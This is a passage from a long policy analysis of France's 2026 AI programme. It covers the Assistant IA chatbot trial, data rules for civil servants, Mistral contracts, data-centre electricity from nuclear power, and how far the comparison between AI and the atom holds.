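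The survey answers probably also make the tool look better than it is. The finance ministry's first questionnaire drew 1,359 replies and its last only 465, and people who had lost interest were the most likely to stop answering. About 86% of respondents belonged to category A, the senior grade of the civil service, and only 20% were beginners with generative AI. A million employees will include many more beginners, and 43% of the beginners in the trial said they used the chatbot for just one purpose.

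Checking also takes time. One manager said the tool saved no time overall because managers had to validate everything. The evaluators list 13 "debts", meaning drawbacks that appear only after the first gains, including extra supervision, weaker skills and dependence on a supplier. The short timed test could not measure any of these.

DINUM's own figures suggest fairly light use of the tool, though DINUM presents them as evidence of a strong impact. In the first six months, 10,000 users sent just over half a million messages, about 50 each or two a week, and uploaded more than 150,000 documents.

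No usage figures since the June launch seem to be public. The state's messaging service, Tchap, gives a rough idea of the gap between access and use. It has a simpler purpose and had been promoted for several years, yet in April 2026 it had a little over 400,000 regular users for nearly 800,000 accounts.

### One million or two million employees

Amiel's office gave the figure of one million, out of 2.6 million state employees. Amiel said the tool was for all state employees "qui en ont besoin" (who need it). That probably explains why the figure is lower than the total, since teachers in front of a class and police officers on patrol have little use for a chatbot. ChannelNews compares the million with 5.7 million public employees, a total that also includes local authority and hospital staff.

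KultureGeek gives two million for the June launch without explaining the figure, but one million is more reliable because it comes directly from the minister's office. That figure counts the people who are allowed to use the chatbot, and the number who do is certainly smaller. The two million could be a rough version of the 2.6 million total, or it could include people who work for public bodies under the ministries, whom DINUM lists among the intended users. The target may also have grown, since Valentin quotes a government promise to give all public employees a single assistant by the end of 2026.

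### The rules on sensitive data and ChatGPT

Many civil servants were using AI long before the state gave them a tool. DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), a survey by the directorate that evaluated the trial, found that 89% of respondents already used AI at work and 55% used tools outside the official framework. Only 31% had received training from their employer. Keen users were probably more likely to respond, given such high shares, but unofficial use is still a problem because officials who paste case files into a free chatbot send personal data to a company with which the state has no contract.

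Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, presented the government's answer as a ban on ChatGPT for civil servants. DINUM's guide is less strict. It allows employees to use commercial tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini only exceptionally, and only if their administration explicitly allows the tool and the information is fit for anyone to publish online. Some administrations buy versions with stronger data guarantees, but their staff must still ask which data they may enter.

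Under the guide, employees may summarise a published parliamentary report with a commercial tool if their ministry permits it. For minutes of an internal meeting that include names and opinions, they may use only the administration's own tool. They should not use AI to compare job applicants unless their administration has formally approved a procedure, because European law treats this use as high-risk. For classified information, they may use only tools specifically approved for it.

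Each administration decides what data its staff may enter into Assistant IA, so not every kind of sensitive data is automatically allowed. Some testers said the ban on sensitive data was an obstacle to using the chatbot. The guide has no legal force of its own, and a ministry's charter takes precedence over it.

Under the guide, employees must also say when AI has played a substantial part in a document or decision, and they remain responsible for the result. The guide recommends translating a five-line email with an ordinary online translator, which uses less energy.

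### How sovereign Assistant IA is

At the launch, Amiel called the tool "parfaitement souverain" (perfectly sovereign), according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026). That claim can be tested against the circular Lecornu signed in February, which defines digital sovereignty as a nation's ability to act autonomously in strategic fields by controlling its dependence on suppliers from outside Europe. The definition covers the whole chain, from infrastructure, software and services to hosting and hardware. Schaer told the inquiry that, in practice, DINUM looks for protection from foreign laws that apply across borders and the ability to replace any component.

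| Layer | What Assistant IA relies on | Under French or European control? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral AI's models | Yes, though the company owns them |
| Hosting | A SecNumCloud service, run by Outscale in the trial | Yes |
| Chips | Graphics processors, almost certainly imported | No |
| Ownership | French companies, one with large foreign investors | Mostly |
| Applicable law | French and European law | Yes, as long as ownership does not change |

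The trial agreement describes Mistral's models as proprietary, so the state pays for access to models it cannot keep. But DINUM controls the interface of Assistant IA and could in principle connect it to a different model, most obviously the open-weight Mistral Large 4. GenIAl uses open-weight models and depends less on any one supplier.

In his written question in July, Valentin also complained that the government had not made the hosting infrastructure public, and asked whether it had the SecNumCloud qualification. For the trial, the answer was already available in the November 2025 agreement, which the ministry undertook to publish. It names a dedicated SecNumCloud infrastructure with Outscale, a subsidiary of the French software company Dassault Systèmes. Schaer also named Outscale to the inquiry in April. *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium on SecNumCloud*,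 an undated company post by Deun, confirms that Outscale runs the Mistral Medium model on qualified infrastructure.

Valentin had better grounds for asking about the enlarged service. CommentCaMarche's *Pour une IA souveraine, le Gouvernement déploie son ChatGPT français dans l'administration* (2026) reported at the launch that it ran on a SecNumCloud service but did not name the provider, which is probably Outscale. It is unclear whether the government answered Valentin. He also asked whether a tool on non-sovereign infrastructure could count as sovereign, but that question does not seem to apply here.

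Valentin says that Mistral's main investors are not European, but does not name them. DINUM's guide tells staff that checking where the servers are is not enough, and that they should also look at a supplier's home country, shareholders and subcontractors. Its main concern is the Cloud Act, a US law that can apply to data stored in Europe if a company under American law operates or controls the service. Foreign investment alone does not bring a French company under the act, but an American takeover of Mistral or Outscale would.

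Assistant IA is clearly not sovereign in its chips. When DINUM brought ministries together in April to plan how to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, graphics cards were among the priorities. By the government's own definition, then, Amiel exaggerated in calling the tool "perfectly sovereign". A safer claim would have been that no American company can read the data or switch off the service. The order that cut off Fable 5 in June would not have affected Assistant IA.

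### What the state inspectorates found

France's inspectorates for finance (IGF), social affairs (IGAS) and general administration (IGA) studied AI across the public sector in a report dated April 2026 and put online in July. The first recommendation of *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) is to give all public employees a secure general-purpose AI tool. The June launch partly met this recommendation. But the inspectors considered specialised tools for particular jobs the most promising, provided the people who do those jobs help design them.

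The strongest measured results come from tools with a narrow purpose:

- Staff answering users of the Services Publics+ programme searched documents with AI and cut the average reply time from 19 days to three. Users were also more satisfied.
- In Plaisir, a town west of Paris, a conversational agent reduced the share of lost calls from 55% to 8%.
- The finance ministry's legal department halved the time it spent on documentary research.

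These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes made at the same time may explain part of the improvement. The gains are still much larger than the two to five minutes saved in the Assistant IA test.

The state's purchasing directorate expects its buyers to save more than 60% of the time they spend finding suppliers. The inspectors used an International Labour Organization method to estimate how many jobs AI could affect. In theory, one public employee in five is significantly exposed, mostly in administrative and support work, while half are barely exposed. The inspectors stress that exposure does not predict productivity, since AI may improve the quality of work without making it faster.

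They found costs hard to estimate and often higher than planned. The state's standard method for judging digital projects leaves out indirect costs and what happens over a tool's life. The €700,000 given for Assistant IA may therefore be too low. It includes access to Mistral's models, but if it leaves out training, support and the hours employees spend checking answers, the real cost is considerably higher.

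Spending on AI had been low. Between 2023 and 2025, DINUM committed €8.7 million, the ministries €26.2 million and the public employment service, France Travail, €18.7 million. The total of about €54 million is a twelfth of the €655 million Lecornu announced for AI as a whole.

The inspectors saw poor coordination as a greater obstacle than a lack of ideas. DINUM had counted more than 140 AI products in central government, and the number of projects per ministry ranged from none to 74. Several ministries had separately built similar chatbots. Digital departments ran most of the projects, often without senior managers who could reorganise work around the new tools, and much of the data was hard to share. The inspectors warned of a "cimetière des preuves de concept" (a graveyard of proofs of concept), filled with prototypes that work in a demonstration but nobody adopts.

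### GenIAl outside defence and the September contract

GenIAl is one of the overlapping chatbots the inspectors name. Lecornu promised to share it with the justice and interior ministries the same day he announced a single assistant for everyone. The justice ministry had just spent six months testing that assistant. There may be a good reason to give the ministry both, since a system built for a military network could suit more sensitive work, but the government does not seem to have explained what each is for. DINUM's guide lists GenIAl among the tools that ministries may authorise, and says that ministry tools should converge with the shared ones during 2026. It is unclear whether either ministry had received GenIAl by December.

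At the start of September the state signed a further contract with Mistral, worth €6 million over 2026 and 2027. This is more than eight times the announced cost of extending Assistant IA, and the money pays for the specialised work that the inspectors favoured. Mistral is to place its own engineers inside administrations to develop three uses:

- The first is cybersecurity, after hackers broke into the tax administration in the summer and leaked the data of 678,000 individuals and businesses.
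- The justice ministry wants to process large numbers of similar cases faster and relieve the courts.
- The economy ministry wants to target fraud more precisely. Its tax officials have used machine learning for this for several years.

The contract followed a public tender and is not exclusive. The administrations will host the data on Mistral's infrastructure, with Outscale or in their own data centres, depending on how sensitive it is. KultureGeek describes the three projects as trials due to start within weeks, and no results were public by early December.

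The engineers are probably the most valuable part of the deal, because a subscription alone isn't enough to adapt a model to court files or tax returns. They could also create a new dependence. If only Mistral's staff understand how a fraud tool works, the state will struggle to change supplier, even if its contract allows it. The inspectors recommended standard clauses to protect the buyer's data and skills in such cases. AMIAD responded to the same problem by hiring its own engineers.

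The government is also trying to steer other public buyers. Journal du Net reports that DINUM and its partners selected about a hundred AI products for administrations after a call in April 2025. In June 2026 Amiel signed an agreement with UGAP, the central public purchasing body, which has to help buyers identify and reduce critical dependencies. Computing accounted for 41% of the €6.4 billion that passed through UGAP in 2025. Shifting even a small share of those orders to French suppliers would be worth far more to them than the Mistral contract.

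### Unions and jobs

Unions asked for conditions on Assistant IA but did not reject it. Luc Farré of UNSA wanted a guarantee that humans would come first throughout the process. Roxane Sirven of the CGT said that the state should not deploy AI without thinking about its purpose, and that AI must not lead to job cuts.

Amiel responded by opening negotiations. The civil service directorate (DGAFP) held the first meeting with unions and public employers on 18 June, according to its *Déploiement et utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique* (2026). Amiel's office hoped for an agreement by the autumn, but none seems to have been announced by early December. In his foreword to DINUM's guide, Amiel writes that "notre IA ne remplacera pas les agents publics" (our AI will not replace public employees). He cannot guarantee this beyond the spring election, since three of the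 leading candidates plan to use AI to cut public jobs.

In the final survey, 76% of employees who had tried the chatbot mentioned errors as a risk, 60% mentioned leaks of sensitive data, and 25% mentioned job losses. Nearly half feared losing knowledge or skills. However, most of the testers held senior posts. Clerical staff, whose work the inspectors consider more exposed, might well have answered differently.

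The tool launched two days before the talks began, so the unions were left to negotiate over something already in service. In the April survey, only 38% of respondents said their employer had involved them in introducing AI. The inspectors found such dialogue rare and recommended more of it, because employees know which tasks are worth automating.

### The health assistant on Ameli

Lecornu wrote on 16 June that "le temps des expérimentations est terminé" (the time for experiments is over), but the health assistant was to begin with a trial by the end of the year. CommentCaMarche gives the assistant's working name as "Chatbot Santé Public".

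Grimal (2026), in *Assurance maladie*, reports that the health minister presented the assistant on 10 November. It is meant to guide patients through the health system, for instance towards the right kind of care, but not to make diagnoses. That limit is the main safeguard known so far, and it may be difficult to keep in practice. If a patient describes chest pain and asks where to go, the assistant would have to judge how urgent the case is without appearing to diagnose it.

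The minister gave no launch date. On 5 December, with less than four weeks of the year left, there was no sign that the trial had started. Lecornu could still meet his deadline with a small test, but hardly with a service open to everyone on Ameli.

The government does not seem to have named a supplier either. Mistral is a plausible choice because it already has a partnership with the public health insurance system. It is also unclear whether the assistant would see a patient's medical or reimbursement records. It could give only general advice without them, but access would require much stronger protection.

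Grimal doubts that the assistant can make up for the shortage of doctors. Guidance helps patients who do not know where to go, but does much less for those who know they need a general practitioner and cannot find one. Doctors do not seem to have published detailed criticism of the Ameli project. At a congress in Nantes in October, doctors and manufacturers discussed their conditions for adopting AI in care more generally. Frapin (2026) reports in *IA en santé* that they wanted tools that are useful, easy to use and properly evaluated, and noted that the benefits remain hard to measure. A public trial of the Ameli assistant could provide such an evaluation if the organisers decide beforehand what to measure, such as wrong referrals and unnecessary emergency visits.

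A French company may also launch a health assistant before the state does. Doctolib, whose appointment-booking service has 50 million users, plans to introduce one from January 2027, according to RTL's *Doctolib* (2026). It will answer patients' health questions and draw on their medical history if they agree. There would still be a case for a public assistant, because the state has no commercial interest in where patients go and could serve people who do not use Doctolib. But it would no longer be offering something patients could not get elsewhere.

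### The public data platform

As far as can be established, by December the government had not opened the promised data platform or published a timetable, a budget or a list of the data it would contain.

DINUM was already doing part of the job. It runs data.gouv.fr, the national website for open public data, and has been testing a server that lets AI assistants consult the site directly. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets assistants use outside tools and data. When a user asks a question, the assistant can search for a relevant dataset, read its description and query some of the files, so the user doesn't have to visit the website.

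Cécile Le Guen, a senior DINUM official responsible for data, presented the project in Nantes on 22 September. Alliancy's *Avec MCP, la DINUM branche data.gouv sur les agents IA* reports that the server received 21 million requests in its first month. This figure does not show how many people used it, because an assistant may send many requests to answer one question. Much of the feedback came from the private sector.

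DINUM hopes that assistants will make fewer mistakes about France if they consult official data instead of relying on what they learned in training, but they could still misread that data. Le Guen acknowledged that the results were very difficult to audit. DINUM was also using about 20 datasets to test a search tool that takes questions in ordinary language, but the demonstration planned for Nantes did not work.

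It is unclear whether this server is the promised platform, a first stage of it or a separate project. It supports Lecornu's aim of making public data easier to use in AI, but it builds on work that DINUM began in 2022 to make datasets easier for software to use. If the government later presents it as the new platform, most of the work will predate Lecornu's announcement.

The server also covers only open data, which anyone could already download. Restricted data, such as health records, is often more valuable to researchers, but access to it faces legal and political obstacles as well as technical ones. The national health data platform, formerly the Health Data Hub, relied on Microsoft to host it. Schaer told the parliamentary inquiry that DINUM had expressed many reservations about a plan for an interim solution. The government then dropped that plan and sped up the move to a trusted host.

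Opening data to AI does not by itself make France more independent. At the Nantes event, a member of a project with the national mapping institute described using Claude, an assistant from the American company Anthropic, to combine data from data.gouv.fr with the institute's own and map successful state schools in disadvantaged areas.

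## Nuclear electricity, data centres and imported chips

Assistant IA and the services Lecornu has promised depend on data centres, which need a great deal of electricity at all hours. French nuclear power contributes directly to French AI by helping to supply it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron joked that a friend across the ocean said "drill, baby, drill", whereas in France it was "plug, baby, plug", meaning that the country already had the power and companies only had to connect (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025).

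### How much electricity France has to spare

RTE, which runs the high-voltage grid, puts gross French consumption in 2025 at 446.2 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), almost the same as the year before. France produces about 96 TWh a year more than it uses and sells the surplus to its neighbours, according to Journal du Net's *La puissance électrique des data centers franciliens pourrait être multipliée*. Nuclear power supplied about 68% of production in 2025, according to an RTE figure cited in Clubic's *Pour alimenter les géants de l'IA, Emmanuel Macron promet 8 nouveaux réacteurs*. That is roughly 370 TWh.

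This electricity is also unusually clean. Producing a kilowatt-hour in France emits roughly 20 grams of carbon dioxide, compared with around 400 at a gas-fired power station. Technology companies that have promised to cut their emissions therefore have a reason to be interested in French electricity.

Data centres use little of this power so far. Those connected directly to RTE's network consumed almost 1 TWh in 2025, and those on the local distribution network consumed 3 TWh in 2024. Journal du Net's figures imply a total closer to 10 TWh, probably because they include computer rooms inside other buildings. RTE expects data-centre consumption to triple by 2035, which would still leave most of today's surplus.

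In an interview reported in early December 2026, Macron presented nuclear power as an advantage in AI and promised to confirm within days the eight further reactors that the energy plan had left optional. The estimated cost of the first six has risen again, to €72.8 billion in 2020 euros. Since none of those six will open before 2038, French AI will have to rely on EDF's existing reactors for the next decade.

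### One gigawatt for a year

Developers now measure the largest planned AI sites in gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 8.76 TWh (1 GW × 8,760 hours). France's 57 reactors each produce about 6.5 TWh a year on average, since many are smaller than a gigawatt and all stop for refuelling and repairs. The data centre would need the output of about one and a third average reactors.

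The data centre would also use about 9% of France's surplus electricity. France could in principle supply nearly eleven such centres without building a reactor, but it would then have no surplus left to export or to power the factories, cars and lorries it wants to switch from oil and gas.

The annual figure also doesn't show winter peaks in demand. French demand peaked at 88 GW in 2025, and a data centre that runs constantly adds its full load to such peaks, when the country has the least power to spare. Operators could agree to use less power for those few hours, though an owner of expensive chips will want to keep them running.

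### From the reactor to the model

France has the most control at the start of the chain. State-owned EDF runs the reactors, which need imported uranium, but uranium is easy to stockpile. The state also has a lot of influence over land. By the time of the summit it had identified 35 possible sites for data centres, six of which EDF owned (EDF, 2025). According to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*, EDF began by offering four of its industrial sites, with about 2 GW available between them, and said that land already connected to the grid would save developers several years.

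Connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than getting permits and constructing the building. RTE typically has to lay about four kilometres of high-voltage line across about four municipalities, at an average cost of €30 million. In the most crowded parts of the Paris region, operators wait up to nine years, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*. RTE offers a fast track that can shorten the wait to four years for campuses above 400 MW on land the state has chosen.

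RTE still handles requests in order of arrival, so developers who may never build can hold up those who are ready. In February 2025, RTE (2025) found that fewer than 15% of all projects with a right to connect, including factories, had signed a contract for the connection work. Fabrice Coquio of Digital Realty, an American data-centre operator, complains about speculators who hope to resell land with a promise of electricity. In January 2027, RTE plans to propose rules that favour the most solid projects.

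French firms can construct data centre buildings, but most of the money goes on the equipment inside them. The American company Equinix plans a 250 to 380 MW campus in Bordeaux. The buildings should cost €3 billion, and filling them with AI servers could cost another €12 billion, according to LeMagIT's *Datacenters pour l'IA*. Four fifths of the investment would then pay for equipment whose most valuable parts, the chips, come from abroad.

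France is weakest in chips. Nvidia and other American companies design the most powerful ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. LeMagIT's *Gigafactories IA en Europe* describes countries and cloud companies competing for scarce Nvidia chips. If the US government stopped sales, the chips already in France would keep working, so the effect would be less sudden than the loss of Fable 5 in June. But their owners could not buy more or replace outdated ones.

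On 1 December 2026 the government presented an electronics strategy for the period to 2035. It relies on FD-SOI, a way of making chips on a thin insulating layer that reduces their power consumption. The CEA's electronics laboratory in Grenoble helped develop FD-SOI, which suits chips inside cars and machines better than the large processors that train frontier models. Lausson (2026) points out in *La France a un plan pour s'imposer dans les puces pour IA* that the government had already announced the €550 million for the strategy in May, and that the strategy's flagship processor is still made in Taiwan. In an earlier attempt to expand chipmaking in France, the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries never went ahead with a planned investment, despite large public subsidies.

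The companies at the end of the chain run the servers and sell computing to customers. The think tank Choiseul (2025) estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other mostly American cloud companies hold 70% of the market. A French hospital or bank may therefore use a model that runs in France on electricity from a French reactor, and still depend on an American company for the chips, the cloud service and the model itself. Servers in France would not have kept Fable 5 available in June.

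### What became of the €109 billion

Macron told the summit that companies had confirmed €109 billion of French and foreign private investment "for the years to come". The figure was a total of pledges for data centres and other AI projects.

The official review a year later covered land and reserved power, not working data centres. According to the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), the state had identified 63 suitable sites, and developers had secured 26 of them. Thirteen investors had announced projects at the summit or at later investment events, and more than three quarters of them had found a site or were close to doing so. Developers wanted 28.6 GW in total, and had both a site and a commitment to connect it for 5.8 GW.

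| Project | Main backers | Planned power | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus IA, Fouju | MGX (United Arab Emirates), Bpifrance, Mistral AI, Nvidia | 240 MW by end of 2027, 700 MW by end of 2029, up to 1,400 MW later | Grid contract signed, six legal challenges |
| Escaudain | Data4 (Canadian-owned) | Over 700 MW possible | Planned |
| Montereau | OpCore, part of the French group Iliad | Over 700 MW possible | Planned |
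| Bordeaux | Equinix (United States) | 250–380 MW | Opening planned for 2028 |

Fouju, south-east of Paris, is the most important of these. In January 2026 its backers signed RTE's first fast-track contract. MGX's investment is €50 billion, almost half of the summit total, according to a question put to the government in the Assemblée nationale. By June 2026 MGX and its partners had doubled the project's planned capacity to 3 GW, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). Fouju can take only 1.4 GW, so the rest would presumably have to go elsewhere.

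Fluidstack, a cloud start-up, pledged €10 billion in 2025 for a large supercomputing centre and then abandoned it. The Japanese group SoftBank has since promised up to €75 billion, which would more than replace that loss, but it has many other AI commitments to finance. Its three planned sites in northern France would need nearly twice the output of the country's most modern nuclear plant. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reports that more data-centre projects followed in November at Choose France, the government's investment summit.

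None of the four projects in the table seems to have been running by early December 2026, but even the fast track takes years, so this does not show that they have failed. The new sites would be several times larger than the most powerful data centre in France in July 2025, which had a capacity of 250 MW.

Mistral's own data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, is much smaller but already open. The company planned about 40 MW for the site and chose Nvidia chips. At full power it would use about 0.35 TWh a year, a twentieth of an average reactor's output. It is probably the best example of the chain Macron described, since a French company trains and sells its own models there using French electricity, and only the chips are American.

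Requests for power, meanwhile, have grown far faster than construction. The Shift Project, a think tank that works on energy and climate, studied the new centres in *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026). It found that reserved power had risen from 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to Breizh-info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). If all these centres were built and ran at full power, they would use almost twice the surplus:

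| Capacity | Power | Use at full power all year | Share of the 96 TWh surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju at the end of 2029 | 0.7 GW | 6 TWh | 6% |
| Secured sites, January 2026 | 5.8 GW | 51 TWh | 53% |
| Reserved power, October 2026 | 21 GW | 184 TWh | 192% |
| Power sought, January 2026 | 28.6 GW | 251 TWh | 261% |

Electricity use will almost certainly fall short of the figures in the last two rows. Many projects will fail, and data centres in the Paris region use on average only 20 to 40% of the power they reserve. At that rate, 21 GW of reserved power would mean 37 to 74 TWh a year, which France could supply today. But AI centres may well run closer to their limit than ordinary ones. The Shift Project thinks data centres could use up to 117 TWh a year by 2050, more than the current surplus.

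### The Plan Prométhée

A much larger proposal, the Plan Prométhée, appeared in the review Le Grand Continent on 8 July 2026. Named after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, it is a private proposal, not government policy. It was written by AI entrepreneurs Tristan Claret-Trentelivres and Aymeric Roucher, senior civil servant and essayist Raphaël Doan, and Victor Storchan, who works on technology and finance. Their second article, *Le prix de l’indépendance à l’âge de l’IA* (2026), explains how to pay for the plan.

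They want France to enter the race for frontier models within three years, at a cost of €620 billion. Most of the money would be private, from French savings and international investors. The sum is almost 950 times Lecornu's €655 million. Without adjusting for inflation, it is also more than three times the Cour des comptes' figure for the whole civil nuclear programme.

The plan's first version set a target of 12 GW of computing capacity by 2029 and a research community of about 1,700 leading scientists, according to Freilich's *Frankreichs „Operation Prométhée“*. About 95% of the money would go to data centres, power supply and other infrastructure. The plan was modelled on the nuclear programme but ruled out a state AI company. It called for public investment of about 1.5% of national output a year and a special law to speed up permits.

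The introduction to Atlantico's *Compétition mondiale sur l’IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (2026) describes the plan as something "la France" wants to do, but Lecornu has not adopted it, and nothing in his August post approaches its scale.

The plan calls its financing entirely realistic, but the electricity looks harder to secure. Twelve gigawatts at full power would use 105 TWh a year, which is more than the entire surplus, and would be needed nine years before the first new reactor is due. France would also need the equivalent of 17 sites like Fouju, each with the 700 MW that RTE has promised there by the end of 2029. The plan is useful mainly as an estimate of what it might cost to match the American leaders, and it suggests that the state could not fund this with its own money.

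### Who gains from cheap power

François Ruffin, a left-wing MP running for president, argues that France is giving its advantage away. His campaign's proposal, Nous Président !'s *Plan DATA CENTERS* (2026), accepts that French researchers, companies and public bodies need computing capacity. But he objects that the state offers data centres fast connections and lower electricity taxes and asks for nothing in return, while most of the value goes back to the United States, whose companies design and sell the services.

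The ownership figures support his argument, since French companies hold only 9% of the reserved power, by the Shift Project's count. Ordinary electricity users also pay about 30% of the cost of connection works through the network charge on their bills. Foreign buyers could reserve French power for a long time. Since January 2026, EDF has offered contracts that allocate part of its nuclear output to a large customer, and EGE (2026), a business school in Paris, recommends using them widely for data centres. If American companies signed first, there might be less low-cost power left for Mistral when it needed it.

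Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, similarly argued at a G7 lunch on AI in June 2026 that Europe would lose its energy advantage unless it found a way to direct cheap electricity towards its own models. Marzolf and Herrero (2026) report in *France's edge in AI race is cheap energy* that presidential candidates from Philippe to the Greens and the Rassemblement national want European companies to have some form of preferential access.

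Supporters of the data centres point first to jobs and taxes. One operator told an Assemblée nationale hearing that it had invested €2.5 billion in France since 1999. It employs 400 people, supports a little over 1,500 more jobs at its subcontractors, and expects to pay about €9 million in local taxes in 2026. The taxes are welcome income for a small town, but the investment supports only one job per €1.3 million, even counting subcontractors, which makes jobs a weak reason to give up scarce power that a factory could use.

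A better reply is that France already exports its surplus electricity, so foreign industry already benefits from French reactors. If a data centre in France buys that electricity instead, EDF still gets paid, and the country also collects taxes and gains some construction and maintenance work. As long as there is a surplus, a foreign-owned data centre probably leaves France slightly better off. The argument weakens as the surplus shrinks, because data centres would then compete with French factories for electricity and push up the price for everyone.

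None of this gives France control, but reserved computing capacity could give it some. The French consortium AION, which includes EDF, Orange and Iliad, hopes to win European support for a large AI computing centre spread over several sites, starting with 100 MW. If the EU selects a French project, the state has promised to buy €100 million of its computing capacity starting in 2027, mainly for research and hospitals, according to Alliancy's *La France candidate pour accueillir une AI Gigafactory soutenue par l'Union européenne*.

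The state could also demand capacity from foreign developers, as Le Pen proposes: 250 MW for each one-gigawatt centre, or about six times the power Mistral planned for its own site. The state would do best to ask before it grants a fast connection, while the developer still needs something from it. The law now lets the government speed up permits for data centres by classifying them as projects of major national interest, but EGE warns that this takes away local councils' power to negotiate. EGE suggests a binding agreement between the state, the municipality and the operator, with measurable commitments on local jobs, reuse of waste heat and published consumption figures. Such an agreement could easily include a clause on computing capacity, though whoever used the capacity would still need Nvidia or another foreign supplier to renew the chips.

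## Where the comparison with the atom holds and where it fails

Lecornu argues by analogy that because AI is like the atom and France succeeded with the atom, France can succeed with AI. This works only if AI shares the features that made the nuclear programme succeed. France built most of its reactors well because it had one public buyer, long-term funding, its own engineers, a stable design and output that was easy to measure. AI could lack all five even if it is as important as nuclear technology.

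*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The similarities they mention mostly concern the stakes. Both technologies could transform society, have civil and military uses, and give countries strategic power. The differences are more practical. AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and outsiders struggle to check what a developer is doing. These findings lend support to Lecornu's claim that AI will matter as much as the atom, but not to his claim that France can repeat its nuclear success.

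### Seven features compared

| Feature | The atom | AI | Does it support a state-led national programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and military use | A few large users | Users in almost every trade | For defence |
| Balance of power | A small arsenal can be enough | No obvious point at which a country has enough | For a large effort, but not for any particular method |
| Who leads | States, at first | Companies | No |
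| Scarce inputs | Uranium, which keeps for years | Chips, which quickly become outdated | Only if France could make the chips |
| Copying | Difficult | Easy once a model's files are public | Mostly no |
| Pace | Reactors run for decades | New models appear every few months | Only for power supply and buildings |
| Measuring success | Megawatts and hours of operation | Test scores, a poor guide to usefulness | Weakly |

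France's early reactors produced both electricity and plutonium. Mistral's models also have civil and military uses, since they help ministries summarise documents and help the armed forces ministry plan naval missions. This overlap is a good reason for the state to keep its own AI experts, as it does at AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency. But EDF could choose one reactor design because it was the only customer. AI has many customers, and no ministry could choose one product for every hospital, law firm and farm.

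The balance of power gives France a stronger reason to act. Zaidi and Dafoe observe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country is sure it can retaliate. France could therefore build a credible deterrent without matching the superpowers' arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, so a country whose adversary has a better model could remain at a disadvantage for as long as the gap lasts.

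AI might even weaken France's existing deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where nuclear submarines are hiding. France has relied on such submarines since 1972. The idea is speculative, but it gives France a more serious reason to invest in AI than any in the accounts of Lecornu's post.

States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while companies lead in AI. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined the leaders for lunch. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes placing market leaders alongside states as a French diplomatic strategy dating from the 2025 Paris summit. At the lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI urged governments to set the rules, telling them, "Do not cede your responsibilities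 to AI labs like mine," according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

The US government has shown that a state can have power over AI without building it. Its June order took two models offline within hours. It has also set up a voluntary scheme that lets officials examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release, as Axios (2026) reported in September. France has much less of this power because the leading AI companies are not French, and it cannot direct Mistral as it once directed EDF.

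Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Both are physical, hard to produce and essential, so a government can track them and restrict their sale. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium.

The parallel has limits. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who point out that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. They also note that publishing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent, since anyone who downloads it can skip training, the stage that needs the most chips.

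The parallel with uranium is a warning for France. The state secured its nuclear fuel by searching for uranium and then building an enrichment plant. The AI equivalent would be a factory for the most advanced chips, which the electronics strategy of December 2026 does not provide. Such a factory would be expensive, slow to build and useful for years, so it would suit the old French method better than a chatbot does. But France would probably need European partners to afford it.

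Unlike a reactor, an open-weight model can be copied by anyone in hours. This lets France use Chinese models, but it also makes a national programme harder to justify, because foreign competitors could use an open French model just as freely. Secrecy offers limited protection. Hatz cites Ord's finding that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bomb. But the best American models remain closed, so copying does not remove the leaders' advantage.

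The pace of AI is most clearly a problem for the Messmer method. EDF could order 34 reactors of one size because the design was still good when it finished the last of them. If a state ordered 34 identical AI systems, some would be outdated before the last arrived. Grid connections and data-centre buildings change more slowly, so long-term state planning still makes sense for them.

Finally, EDF could count megawatts, but AI has no equally good measure. Developers publish test scores for their models, but Narayanan warns in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, that such scores do not show whether products are useful. The government's headline figure for Assistant IA measures only access. A better measure would be how long the public waits for an answer.

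The nuclear method suits the physical parts of AI, which are slow to build, long-lasting and easy to count. It is much less suited to models and services, which make up most of Lecornu's list.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Lecornu said in 2024 that AI would help countries avoid war, but did not explain how. AI safety researcher Hendrycks offers one possible explanation with his co-authors, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They reject comparisons with electricity and the printing press, which they think leave out the danger to national security.

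Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that built it first might dominate its rivals, or it might lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so they would have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

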